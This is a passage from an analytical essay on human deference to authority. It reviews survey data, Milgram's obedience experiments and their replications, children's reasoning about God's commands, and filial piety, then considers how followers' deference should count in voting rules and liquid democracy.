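The highest figure comes from the United States, where the World Values Survey recorded 67.3% in favor of following instructions in the early 1980s, but it isn't comparable with those in the table because the survey's first wave used different wording. It described following instructions "in principle" and only included those related to the job. The alternative was also more extreme, that nobody should be expected to follow instructions without being convinced. Someone who thinks workers should usually do as they're told would find it easier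 to agree with following instructions under this wording.

### Why the answers barely match obedience in children

*Just Do Your Job* (Campante and Chor, 2017) compared people's answers about following instructions at work with whether they chose obedience as an important quality for children. The correlation was only 0.04. If both questions had yes-or-no answers, this would mean that roughly 38% of people who chose obedience for children favored following instructions at work, compared with 34% of everyone else.

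Campante and Chor offer two explanations. One is that the question about children limits respondents to five choices. The other is that the two questions capture different attitudes. For example, a father who wants his six-year-old to obey may still expect his boss to give him reasons.

The format of the list probably weakens the correlation but is unlikely to hide a strong one. If most people had a single general attitude to authority that showed up in both answers, the gap should be much wider than four points. An estimate that substitutes either answer for the other will therefore count many of the wrong people.

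In an earlier draft, Campante and Chor also reported a correlation of 0.04 between their national measures of the two attitudes. That figure is less informative because they built the measures to track changes within each country and warn against using them to compare levels between countries.

### Education and routine work

People with more education were slightly but reliably less likely to favor following instructions. Campante and Chor scored the answers from 1 (must be convinced) to 3 (follow), with "depends" in the middle. Among people in the same country and generation, with similar jobs and families, the score fell by about 0.02 for each step up an eight-step education scale. Someone with a university degree would therefore score about 0.14 lower than someone who didn't finish primary school, a difference of 7% of the scale's range.

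Country, generation, gender, education, occupation and the other characteristics that Campante and Chor included explain only about 9% of the variation in answers about following instructions, so most of the disagreement is between people who share these characteristics.

Campante and Chor mainly studied how these attitudes relate to the work a country does. They measured how far each industry relies on routine tasks, in which workers have to meet preset limits and standards. Knitting mills rank high and drug makers rank low. When a country's workforce became more favorable to following instructions, its exports tended to shift toward more routine industries.

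The effect is modest. Attitudes usually became slightly less obedient over time, and a typical five-year change was associated with about 0.7% lower exports in an industry one standard deviation more routine. The relationship appears only in changes within countries, and Campante and Chor found no reliable tendency for countries with more obedient attitudes to specialize in routine industries.

Campante and Chor also looked for an influence in the other direction. More educated people were generally less deferential, but this difference was smaller among people who had grown up when their country's exports were highly routine, and it almost disappeared in the most routine economies. Exports mattered when people were about 5 to 15 years old, but not once they were adults. Campante and Chor describe the effect as lasting to age 20, but their main estimates at that age are too uncertain to support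 this.

Campante and Chor's explanation is that parents and schools pass on the attitudes they expect employers to reward. A mother in a mill town might teach her son to do what the foreman says so that he keeps his job. Her reason is practical, but he may grow up feeling that people should do what the boss says, and still feel that way after the mill closes. If workers favored following instructions only because it benefited them at work, the economy they worked in as adults should have mattered more than the one they grew up in. The evidence is indirect, since Campante and Chor couldn't observe what parents taught, but it fits the idea that when one generation defers for practical reasons, the next can come to believe that orders should be followed whatever they are.

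### A duty to do what the police say

In 2010, interviewers for the European Social Survey asked people in 26 countries how far it is their duty to do what the police tell them, "even if you don't understand or agree with the reasons". People answered from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). This question is closer to Maria's attitude than the work question is, because it refers to a duty and not to pay or the risk of being fired.

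*Trust and legitimacy across Europe* (Jackson, Kuha and colleagues, 2013) found that the sense of duty was strongest in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Israel, Hungary, Sweden and Cyprus, and weakest in Russia, Ukraine and Slovenia.

When the same people were asked whether all laws should be strictly obeyed, the ranking of countries almost reversed. Agreement was highest in Bulgaria, Greece, Croatia, Russia and Ukraine and lowest in Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Norway. Jackson and colleagues find this puzzling and suggest that the word "all" may appeal to people with an authoritarian outlook.

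Police corruption is another possible reason. Bulgarians, Russians and Ukrainians were also among the most likely to say that their police take bribes. A Bulgarian who says that all laws should be strictly obeyed may be thinking of officers who ask for money, and she has good reason not to feel bound by what those officers tell her. A Dane may move along when a police officer asks him to and still think it is fine to cross an empty street against the light. Neither has a general attitude to authority that a single question could measure.

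In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about four in five agreed that people should obey the law even when it goes against what they think is right. He found that their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether the police and courts treated people fairly than on whether people got the result they wanted. According to the theory that came out of such work, described in *Trust in Justice* (Jackson, Pooler and colleagues, 2011), when police officers, employers, teachers or parents behave fairly and respectfully, the people they direct come to see their authority as legitimate and defer to it.

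Jackson and colleagues had data for 20 countries in 2011, and the results are consistent with this. In countries where people thought the police shared their sense of right and wrong, they usually felt a stronger duty to obey them. The exceptions were Israel, Hungary and the Czech Republic, where people felt a fairly strong duty despite seeing less in common with the police.

This kind of duty is hard to classify. A Dane who feels it doesn't judge each order on its merits, so his deference to individual orders is content-independent. According to the European Social Survey (2023), people who see the police and courts as legitimate tend to obey the law "because it's the law". But the Dane might stop feeling bound at all if the police began taking bribes. He resembles Anna in that respect, but she only wants good advice, while he may think an honest police force has a right to his obedience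 even when its orders are foolish. A discount aimed at Maria could easily apply to him too.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the word "duty" captures a positive sense of obligation rather than fear or powerlessness. Researchers have since developed separate questions for these motives, which suggests that a single question may not distinguish them. For example, someone who tells an interviewer that he has a complete duty to obey the police may mean only that he wouldn't dare to refuse.

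### When religion and science conflict

The World Values Survey also asked, in its two most recent completed waves, whether people agree that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Large majorities in Jordan and Pakistan agree, while few people in Sweden or Japan do.

People who agree with this statement are expressing a belief about what is true, although the word "always" makes it look like a measure of unlimited deference. They resemble the man who thinks his book is infallible. His brother might disagree with the statement and follow the book anyway. The question also doesn't mention commands. A woman may believe her religion's account of how the world began and still ignore its rules about dress.

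### Milgram's experiments

People can't always predict what they would do when an authority is standing beside them. In experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram gave people orders and watched what they did.

Stanley Milgram recruited men through a newspaper advertisement for what he called a study of memory. Each participant read out word pairs to a "learner" in another room, and an experimenter told him to give the learner an electric shock after every mistake, rising in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the participant didn't know that. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter had four set prompts, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the first version Milgram published, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering.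 Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts.

Milgram also changed the setup in many ways to see what made people stop.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| An ordinary man gives the orders | 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 0% |

Milgram's participants obeyed much less when the same instructions came from an ordinary man instead of a scientist, much like the child who has no reason to go to bed when a stranger tells her to. But Anna would also obey the scientist more, because a scientist should know whether the equipment is dangerous, and Milgram's experimenter assured people that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage.

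The other versions of the experiment suggest that deference has limits. Most participants refused to continue when they could see the learner, and nearly all refused when two others had refused first, although the experimenter still wanted them to continue.

Some participants may also have guessed that nobody was being hurt. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues published an analysis by Milgram's assistant that Milgram had never released. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were painful gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. The headline obedience rate of 65% therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger because a scientist told them to.

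### Replications in other countries

In a 2012 review, the psychologist Thomas Blass compared American studies that used Milgram's method with nine from other countries. The average obedience rate was 61% in the United States and 66% elsewhere.

| Country and year of publication | Fully obeyed |
|---|---|
| South Africa, 1969 | 87.5% |
| Italy, 1968 | 85% |
| Germany, 1971 | 85% |
| Austria, 1985 | 80% |
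| Jordan, 1977 (children) | 73% |
| Jordan, 1978 | 62.5% |
| Spain, 1981 | 50% |
| India, 1983 | 42.5% |
| Australia, 1974 | 28% |

These rates don't match what people say about obedience. About half of Indians chose obedience as an important quality for children in 2006, compared with 12% of Germans in the latest survey wave, yet the German participants obeyed twice as often as the Indian ones. The decades between the experiments and the surveys could explain some of this mismatch. The experiments also used small samples, often of students, and varied in who the learner was and how he protested, so we can't use them to rank countries by obedience. They do show that high rates of obedience weren't limited to Americans.

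Modern ethics rules don't allow researchers to put people through the full procedure, so Jerry Burger's California version, reported in 2009, stopped after 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In a comparable version of Milgram's experiment, 79% of the people who went past that point continued to the end. Of Burger's 40 participants, 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance.

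Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues published a similar experiment from Poland in 2017. Of the 40 men and 40 women who took part, 90% pressed the last of ten switches. This result can't show whether Poles are more obedient than Californians, because Burger counted people who were willing to continue after 150 volts, while the Polish team counted people who went up to the tenth switch. Both studies suggest that people still comply about as readily as they did in the 1960s, at least in the early stages.

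### Obeying an order or helping with a project

Milgram thought that participants entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued out of "engaged followership", meaning that they identified with the experimenter and his scientific work and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile.

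Part of their evidence comes from the experimenter's prompts. The second, "The experiment requires that you continue", appeals to the needs of the experiment, while the fourth is a plain order. Burger and his colleagues reviewed their recordings and found that nobody who heard the fourth prompt continued. People who only wanted to obey orders should have found that prompt the most persuasive.

However, the experimenter used the fourth prompt only after the other three had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most determined to stop. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney tried to avoid this problem in a 2014 online study by giving different people different prompts. Participants chose negative words to describe groups of people, and the groups became more and more pleasant. Appeals to science kept people going longer than orders did. This is a fairer comparison of the prompts, but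 insulting a pleasant group online is much easier than shocking a man who is begging to be let out.

Haslam and Reicher also studied comments that Milgram's participants sent him afterward, which are kept at Yale. Many participants were pleased to have helped with important research. But Milgram had already told them that the learner was unharmed and the study was valuable, and anyone told this would have wanted to believe it.

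If Haslam and Reicher are right, most of Milgram's obedient participants had derived deference. They continued for the sake of science and would have had no reason to continue if they had learned that the research was worthless. But a devoted follower could identify completely with a leader and have no goal beyond doing what the leader wants.

### Why obeying under pressure doesn't show that someone values it

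Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled or argued with the experimenter while they kept pressing the switches. A participant who obeyed to the end and later wished he had walked out would be recorded as fully obedient, even though he doesn't want to be someone who obeys such orders. An aggregate of extrapolated preferences should count his wish to have refused.

The setup also made it hard to stop. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before, so a participant never had to decide whether he would do whatever the experimenter said. Refusing at 300 volts would have meant admitting that the 285-volt shock was already wrong. It would also have meant accusing a polite stranger of doing something terrible, which many people find embarrassing enough to put off.

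Some evidence suggests that obedient participants also had more authoritarian attitudes. In 1966, Milgram and Alan Elms compared 20 obedient participants with 20 who had refused, and the obedient group scored higher on a scale of authoritarianism. But the sample was small, and participants answered after the experiment, so some who obeyed may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done.

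Refusing an order to hurt a stranger is equally weak evidence that a person doesn't value obedience, because the order may be beyond the limits of what she thinks she should obey. A better way to find those limits is to ask her calmly which commands she would refuse, as researchers have done with believers and children.

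## Where do people who value obedience draw the line?

Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues have studied what children think an authority can make acceptable. For example, an interviewer might describe a school that forbids both hitting and wearing pajamas, then ask whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. A child who says yes to pajamas and no to hitting thinks the teacher can decide what people wear, but can't make it right to hurt someone.

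In Turiel's social domain theory, the pajama rule is a convention because it depends on how a particular group arranges things, while the rule against hitting is moral because it concerns welfare, justice or rights. Most children find it easy to overrule an imaginary teacher, so interviews about God with children from strict religious communities are a harder test.

### Could God make stealing right?

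In *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality*, Nucci and Turiel (1993) asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children, aged 10 to 16, about four moral rules and seven other rules of their religion. They repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative Jewish and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The main questions, shortened here, are listed in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, Kunzman's (2003) critique of Nucci's conclusions.

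| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Could religious authorities drop the rule against stealing? | Whether leaders can change the rule |
| Would stealing be right for people whose religion has no rule against it? | Whether the rule binds only members |
| Would stealing be right if God had said nothing about it? | Whether the act is wrong without a command |
| Would stealing be right if God had said you should steal? | Whether a command can make a wrong act right |

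Over 90% of the children thought that moral offenses were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. They also generally thought that these acts would be wrong even if God had said nothing about them, and that religious authorities couldn't change the moral rules. They were more willing to say that their religion's other rules applied only to its members and depended on God's word.

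Many of the children's reasons had nothing to do with God. Among the Mennonite children, 40% of the justifications were that the act was hurtful or unjust, compared with 75% among the Jewish children. Kunzman points out that many justifications were of other kinds, and that children who mentioned harm often mentioned God's law too.

These answers are weaker evidence of limits on obedience than they seem. Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, said stealing is wrong because God forbade it, but it still wouldn't be okay if God had never mentioned it. As Kunzman notes, this doesn't show what Sam would think if God commanded something that seemed wrong to him. Maria could know without her priest's help that stealing is wrong, and still steal if he told her to. Only the last question in the table sets a command against the child's own judgment.

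Nucci and Turiel asked 64 Dutch Reform Calvinist children whether God's command could make a harmful act right. Nucci later concluded that even deeply religious children base their morality on criteria independent of God's word. Some interviews in his 2001 book are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Cathy, 10, said that stealing is wrong because it hurts people but would be acceptable if God said so. Faith, 17, placed God's law above her own moral judgment, but she was uncomfortable with the idea of a God who commanded theft and murder. When the interviewer asked whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, she said, "That changes the whole thing," and that she didn't know. Kunzman doesn't report how many children answered like Cathy.

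Kunzman argues that the question about God commanding something wrong is incoherent. Jews, Christians and Muslims usually believe that God is good by nature, so a child who tries to imagine God commanding murder has to imagine that her God doesn't exist.

Faith's hesitation still helps classify her deference. If she would obey God because God is good and knows everything, she resembles Anna, except that she believes her adviser can't be wrong. Nucci thought the children he interviewed accepted God's authority because they assumed that God is good. That makes their deference derived, although they may never receive a command they would refuse. Extrapolation could therefore treat Faith like the man who believes his book is infallible, by testing the belief her obedience depends on, and no discount would be needed.

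Asking people about real religious rules doesn't require them to imagine a different God. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), a Yeshiva University dissertation, describes interviews in which 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents discussed two religious rules that appear to conflict with secular morality. When they saw a clear conflict, most thought that the rule applied only to followers of the religion, and that it would be immoral for anyone else to follow it.

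This is stronger evidence of content-independent deference than the interviews about stealing. Most of these adolescents thought a religious rule could affect whether an act was wrong, even when the act offended their ordinary moral sense. But they may have trusted that God had a good reason for the rule, in which case their deference was derived, like Faith's. The sample is also small and from one religious tradition.

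Younger children may put fewer things beyond God's power. In *Children deny that God could change morality*, Reinecke and Solomon asked 129 American children whether God could change widely shared moral rules, such as the one against calling people mean names. They also asked about disputed moral claims and physical facts, such as fire being hotter than snow. The children were somewhat inclined to say that God's power over morality is limited, but those aged four to six didn't distinguish between the kinds of claim. A child who thinks God couldn't make name-calling right might still call people names if God told her to, so this study too is only indirect evidence about obedience.

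### Korean and Indian children

In *Korean Children's Concepts of Adult and Peer Authority*, Kim (2001) tested whether limits on authority are a Western idea. If they were, children in a culture that emphasizes reverence for authority should accept almost any command from an adult. In the study, 48 Korean children from the first, third and fifth grades judged commands from people who differed in age, social position and knowledge.

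The children accepted a command to stop a fight from adults and other children in positions of authority, and also from an adult without such a position. They rejected commands that failed to prevent harm, even from an adult authority. In an argument about the rules of a game, they cared most about whether the person giving the command knew the rules.

The command's purpose mattered in the fight, and knowledge mattered most in the game. Both findings fit derived deference better than Maria's kind of deference. But the children were judging whether commands were legitimate, which doesn't show whether they would obey them. A six-year-old who thinks a teacher's order is wrong may still follow it when the teacher is standing over her.

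Chinese children also criticize adults. According to Science News' *Morality Play*, the psychologist Charles Helwig and his colleagues interviewed 384 children, teenagers and young adults from Toronto, Nanjing and a farming village in Shandong. Helwig found that even young children sometimes disagreed with parenting practices their culture accepts if they thought the practices were harmful.

Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018), in *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, interviewed 100 Hindu and Muslim children in India, aged 9 to 15. In one story, a boy who isn't Hindu eats beef, which Hindu norms forbid. According to Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance*, most of the children said this was okay. Both groups were more likely to think it wrong for Hindus to break Hindu norms than Muslim ones, and the reverse for Muslims. They thought it was wrong for anyone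 of either religion to harm other people.

The children preferred their own religion, but Dahl told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that the researchers found no evidence that they rejected the other religion's norms. If a Hindu child thinks eating beef is wrong for Hindus and fine for Muslims, she doesn't think it is wrong in itself. She thinks it depends on which religion's rules a person lives under.

This looks like limited deference to religion, covering what to eat but not whether to hurt others. However, a child who says that a Hindu shouldn't hurt anyone hasn't said what a Hindu should do if his religion required it. A rule about beef may also be a custom that nobody in particular commands, like the rule of silence in a library.

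### What children's answers can show about adults

These interviews show that many children can tell the difference between what an authority says and what is right, even in communities that take obedience seriously. An adult who would obey any command therefore probably sees the difference too, but may have decided or learned that obedience matters more.

*Children Deny That God Could Change Morality* considers the possibility that religious teaching gradually leads children to the "theologically correct" view that God is all-powerful and the source of morality. If so, children's answers would underestimate how much adults defer to God. They could also overestimate how much adults defer to parents and teachers, because adults no longer depend on them.

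In a study of adults, Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2019) found that Mormon and Muslim participants treated their religious norms as moral matters, while Jewish participants didn't. Someone who sees fasting as just as much a moral matter as honesty may see no separate moral standard by which to question a religious command.

Asking parents and their children the same questions would give a better comparison. The Developing Belief Network studies how religious ideas develop in different cultures. Under its research protocol, *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior*, parents in some samples will judge the same two religious norms as their children. They won't judge the norms about harm, though, so their answers won't show whether they stop deferring when harm is involved.

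### Adults who believe that morality comes from God

The best evidence of strong deference among adults comes from Piazza and Landy's *Lean not on your own understanding* (2013). They wrote 20 statements about whether morality rests on God's authority, and people rated their agreement with each from 1 to 9. One statement is that immoral acts are immoral because God forbids them. Another is that we needn't try to work out right and wrong, because God has already given us the answers. Agreeing with a third, that an atheist can understand right and wrong, lowers a person's score.

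In two samples of American adults, people with higher scores were less willing to break a rule to bring about a better result. The correlation was −.48 among the 290 people who judged acts such as lying and stealing in general, and −.47 among the 211 who judged 11 specific dilemmas. The correlations for individual dilemmas varied a lot. High scorers were much less willing to approve of assisted suicide (−.47) and somewhat less willing to disobey a teacher (−.31), but no less willing to break a promise (−.02).

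The scale correlated at .53 with the authority foundation, so the two share only about 28% of their variation, and many people will score high on only one. More religious people also had higher authority scores, but this link disappeared once Piazza and Landy controlled for belief in God's moral authority. This helps explain the gap between believers and non-believers on the authority foundation, at least among Americans. People who take their morality from scripture have a reason to honor their parents and rulers if scripture requires it.

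A high score doesn't distinguish Maria's attitude from Anna's. One statement, that God understands morality better than I do, gives a reason to take God's advice, and Anna could say much the same about her priest. Another, that acts are wrong because God forbids them, is closer to Maria's attitude. But people who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the others, and a single factor explained 71% of the variation across all 20 statements. Piazza and Landy's account of divine command theory, the view that God's commands determine what is right, also appeals to God's perfect wisdom and goodness.

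The scale measures a belief about where morality comes from, so it could miss the brother who wants to follow his book but has no belief about whether it is accurate. It could also include people who believe God defines right and wrong but don't care much about doing right.

Strong deference to God can limit deference to other people. If Maria believes that God forbids injuring anyone, whatever the benefits, she has a firm reason to refuse if her priest orders her to injure someone. Her high score would then make it less likely that she would obey him without limit.

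These correlations show who tends to score higher, but they don't measure what share of people believe that morality depends on God's commands. More than a third of the first sample were atheists or agnostics, and most of the religious participants were Christian. Piazza and Landy expect similar results among Jews and Muslims, but not necessarily among Hindus and Buddhists, whose traditions put less emphasis on divine commands.

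### Gratitude and rank in the family

People can also defer to their parents for different reasons. In *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, Bedford and Yeh (2019) explain a model they developed from Chinese history and philosophy. It divides filial piety into two parts. Reciprocal filial piety rests on gratitude and affection, as when a son looks after his mother because she looked after him and he loves her. Authoritarian filial piety rests on family roles, as when a son gives up what he wants because his parents rank above him.

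The questionnaire has eight statements for each part. The authoritarian ones include not marrying someone one's parents dislike and giving up one's aspirations to meet their expectations. *Mental Health of Chinese People During the COVID-19 Pandemic* quotes the one closest to deference regardless of content, taking parents' suggestions "even when I do not agree with them".

Lim, Lau and Cheng (2022), in *Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States*, gave the questionnaire to white and Asian Americans, who answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Scores were comparable between the two groups.

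| Group | Reciprocal piety | Authoritarian piety |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans (141) | 5.81 | 3.10 |
| Asian Americans (111) | 5.76 | 3.54 |

Both groups strongly endorsed gratitude but, on average, leaned against authoritarian piety. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of the white Americans and 35% of the Asian Americans agreed with authoritarian piety more than they disagreed.

Surveys in Chinese-speaking societies have also usually found more support for reciprocal than authoritarian piety, though the levels vary. *A within cultural comparison of filial piety beliefs* (2020), a study of 879 students, found that reciprocal piety was stronger in Taiwan and Macau than in Hong Kong, while authoritarian piety was stronger in Macau than in Taiwan. Comparing these students' scores directly with the American ones would be risky, because *Understanding and assessing personality across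 cultures* found no research on whether the questionnaire gives comparable scores in different cultures. Lim and colleagues' test helps, but all its participants lived in the United States.

Gratitude toward parents is a poor predictor of willingness to obey them. These two kinds of filial piety were almost unrelated among Lim and colleagues' participants (a correlation of .05) and only weakly related in a Chinese sample described in *The role of filial piety and family dysfunction in eating pathology* (.26). A survey that asks only whether people honor their parents will therefore count many people as obedient who are merely grateful.

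Reciprocal and authoritarian piety also seem to lead to different behavior. Lim and colleagues cite a national survey of 1,463 adults in Taiwan, in which people with more reciprocal piety gave their parents more money, help around the house and emotional support. People with more authoritarian piety gave more help around the house, but not more money or emotional support.

Authoritarian piety is closer to Maria's attitude, because the parents' rank is itself the reason to give way. But it may still rest on other values. Bedford and Yeh link it to a need for belonging and a shared identity, and someone who obeys to keep her place in the family might stop if obeying no longer secured it. The statements about marriage and careers also cover only what a person would give up for her parents, not what she would do to someone else for them. A woman might leave the man she loves because her father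 dislikes him, but still refuse to lie in court when he tells her to.

### It depends on whose authority it is

Psychologists long thought that conservatives value obedience more than liberals do. In *Political Conservatives' Affinity for Obedience to Authority Is Loyal, Not Blind* (2014), Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer suspected that this was because words like "obedience" make people think of conservative authorities. Their first two studies confirmed this effect for both "obedience" and "authority".

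In the third study, which named specific authorities, conservatives had a more favorable moral view of obeying conservative authorities, such as commanding officers, and liberals had a more favorable view of obeying liberal ones, such as environmentalists. The two sides agreed about obeying politically neutral authorities, such as office managers. Frimer told Live Science (*Liberals Don't Hate Authority After All*) that he got the idea in Cuba. A friend who was translating for him wouldn't ask two Brazilian socialists why Che Guevara's image was still everywhere, because it might offend them.

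Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi (2014) support the older view. They found that authoritarianism statistically explains differences between liberals' and conservatives' moral intuitions, including those about obeying authority. But people answering a questionnaire about established authorities may think of police officers and generals, so this finding doesn't rule out Frimer and colleagues' explanation.

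Frimer and colleagues' results suggest that deference depends more on what the authority stands for than it seems to. A woman might do whatever the leader of her environmental group tells her, without judging each instruction, but have chosen him because of what he stands for. If she left when he began campaigning for coal mines, that would show her deference came from her concern for the environment. Another member might have joined for the same reason but become so devoted to the leader that she would campaign for coal with him.

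The study doesn't show which of these followers is more common, because it compared authorities whose politics stayed the same. It also measured whether people think obedience is morally good, not whether they would obey. Still, the study gives reason to doubt any estimate based on questions about "authority" in general. Those questions may count a conservative who respects the police as deferential but miss a liberal who is just as loyal to an activist.

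### How much deference is unlimited?

None of these studies asked adults both whether they would keep obeying an authority that proved to be a poor guide and whether they would seriously harm someone if it told them to. The scales for divine authority and filial piety have no items about being ordered to hurt someone, and the interviews about God and harm were with children.

A reasonable guess is that about 5% of the people who express deference to some authority would defer without limit, with a plausible range from 1% to 20%. The guess is low because the Korean children rejected harmful commands from adults, and because much of the deference that looks unlimited, like Faith's, depends on believing that the authority is good. The range extends to 20% because some believers may sincerely answer as Cathy did, and because most of the Orthodox adolescents accepted religious rules that they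 would have called immoral for anyone else.

The other 95% or so have bounded or derived deference, but the evidence is too limited to say how many people have each kind. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they would still follow an authority's harmless instructions after learning that its advice was usually bad.

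## What does deference do inside an aggregation rule?

Suppose 100 people have to choose between plans A and B. For their own reasons, 45 favor A and 35 favor B. The other 20 want whatever one leader wants, and that leader is among the 35 who favor B. If these followers chose for themselves, 12 would pick A and 8 would pick B. The result depends on how the aggregation rule treats their deference.

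| Treatment of the 20 followers | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count their deference | 45 | 55 | B wins |
| Give it half weight | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| Drop it | 45 | 35 | A wins |
| Replace it with their own choices | 57 | 43 | A wins |
| Count it, after the leader switches to A | 66 | 34 | A wins |

A wins here whether the deference is dropped or replaced, but the two methods can produce different winners. If 18 of the followers would have chosen B for themselves, dropping the deference would still make A win 45 to 35, but replacing it would make B win 53 to 47.

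The leader's view counts 21 times, once for herself and once through each of her 20 followers. B would also have 55 votes if she had persuaded those 20 people that it is the better plan, but they might then still favor B after she changed her mind. Followers switch when she does, so her change of mind moves 21 votes, compared with one for an ordinary B supporter.

That makes her worth courting, because someone who wants A to win must convince either her or six B supporters. *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy* (2020) calls people in her position "super-voters" and warns that candidates may make private deals with them instead of trying to please the public. She has this influence because others follow her commands, and she would have it even if her judgment were poor.

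### Is it double counting?

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a community where many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. A government that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible would then favor Sarah, as if the constitution had singled her out. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because her preferences count once as her own and again through other people's preferences, which "incorporate her preferences by reference".

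His remedy was to leave out such preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets for herself, from external preferences, about what others should get. External preferences only partly overlap with deferential ones. Maria's wish to fast when her priest says so is personal, because it concerns her own life, while her wish that the whole town fast because he says so is external. A father who wants his daughter to find a good job has an external preference too, but he isn't deferring to anyone.

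Hart replied that nobody's preferences are counted twice, and that ignoring what Sarah's admirers want for her would undercount them. Dworkin conceded that this would be a fair complaint about votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's success has used up his vote, so throwing it away would cheat him. But in a utilitarian sum, a person who reports an extra preference keeps all his others at full strength.

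Suppose everyone in the example gets 10 units of satisfaction if their own choice wins, and each follower gets another 10 if the leader's choice wins. B then wins by 630 to 570, and the followers, who are a fifth of the population, supply a third of the units. Now suppose each follower has 10 units in total, split equally between her own choice and the leader's. A wins by 510 to 490. So Dworkin's complaint applies to a sum that doesn't limit how many units each person has, and Hart's reply is stronger when everyone has the same number.

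Dworkin later said that "double counting" only summarized his argument, which was that utilitarianism rests on weighing everyone's preferences equally, so it can't also work to satisfy the wish that some people's preferences weigh more. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that we can think a view false and still count the satisfaction of people who hold it without contradiction. He agrees with Dworkin that external preferences should be left out, but thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because it persuades only those who have already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) also doubts that there is a contradiction. If a Nazi's preference won a utilitarian count, it would win for utilitarian reasons, which would undercut his claim that his own theory is true.

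Even if Dworkin is right, his argument doesn't apply to every follower. Sarah's admirers want the procedure itself to favor her. Maria just wants to do what her priest says, and she may have no opinion about how much his preferences should count.

### Delegating as a use of one's vote

A defender of the followers can go further than Hart and say that they have delegated their votes, which is normal. Under a voting system called liquid democracy, people can vote directly on each issue or hand their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. According to *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021), parts of the idea go back to Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) in 1884, and Google has tried a version of it. If the 20 followers used such a system, the leader would cast 21 votes, and nobody would say the count was wrong.

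*Democratically Elected Aristocracies* (Heyd and Segal 2002) defends a more ambitious scheme. Voters first decide how much weight different people should have on an issue, and the procedure averages their answers. Everyone then votes on the issue with those weights. New Yorkers might give extra weight to downtown Manhattan residents when voting on how to rebuild the area, and someone who knows nothing about a subject might give herself no weight.

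Suppose the 100 people use this scheme, with the followers giving all their weight to the leader and the other 80 giving everyone an equal share. Averaging gives the leader 20.8 votes and everyone else 0.8. If the followers then vote for what they would choose themselves, B wins by 54.4 to 45.6, almost the same result as counting their deference. But if they also vote as the leader does, B gets 64. The scheme can therefore count the followers' deference twice, and it reduces the weight of votes from people who never agreed to defer.

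Delegation also differs from Maria's deference, because she would leave her vote with the priest even if he got things wrong. *Votiverse* (2026), a proposed platform for liquid democracy, lets people withdraw a delegation at any time before voting closes, or override it by voting directly. Heyd and Segal limit their scheme to particular issues and would not use it to elect representatives. A person who delegates her vote on the water supply to an engineer, and takes it back when the engineer gets things wrong, is deferring as Anna does.

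Long habits of delegation might also make it harder to work out what followers would choose for themselves. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) considers "digital twins", AI models that vote on a person's behalf. It warns that people who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. It also finds that estimates of people's preferences can improve on average while remaining less accurate for some citizens than for others. Replacing deference with an estimate of what followers would choose raises the same two problems. In the example, the estimate could be somewhat wrong without changing the result, since A would still win if only 6 of the 20 followers really preferred it.

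### When delegating makes decisions more accurate

Most research on whether liquid democracy works assumes that a question has a right answer and that some voters are more likely than others to know it. Even then, delegating to those voters can do harm.

If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, their mistakes tend to cancel out and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If one voter is instead right 80% of the time and the other 100 delegate to her, the group is right only 80% of the time, even though every delegator chose someone more competent than herself.

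*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) describes the general result that any "local" delegation mechanism that meets some minimal conditions will sometimes concentrate power so much that accuracy suffers, even if people delegate only to more competent voters. Later work found cases where such mechanisms do much worse than either direct voting or a dictatorship. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) modeled voters who choose rationally whether to delegate and found that their average accuracy could rise or fall by as much as 50 percentage points.

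These are extreme cases, and delegation often does better. According to *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), when voters choose delegates independently and only slightly prefer the more competent ones, power stays spread out and delegation is at least as accurate as direct voting. The followers in the example don't meet this condition, because all 20 chose the same person.

People may also delegate too much. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites two experiments in which participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and did worse than they would have under majority voting. It also warns that if people could delegate to AI agents, a single capable agent might collect a great many people's votes.

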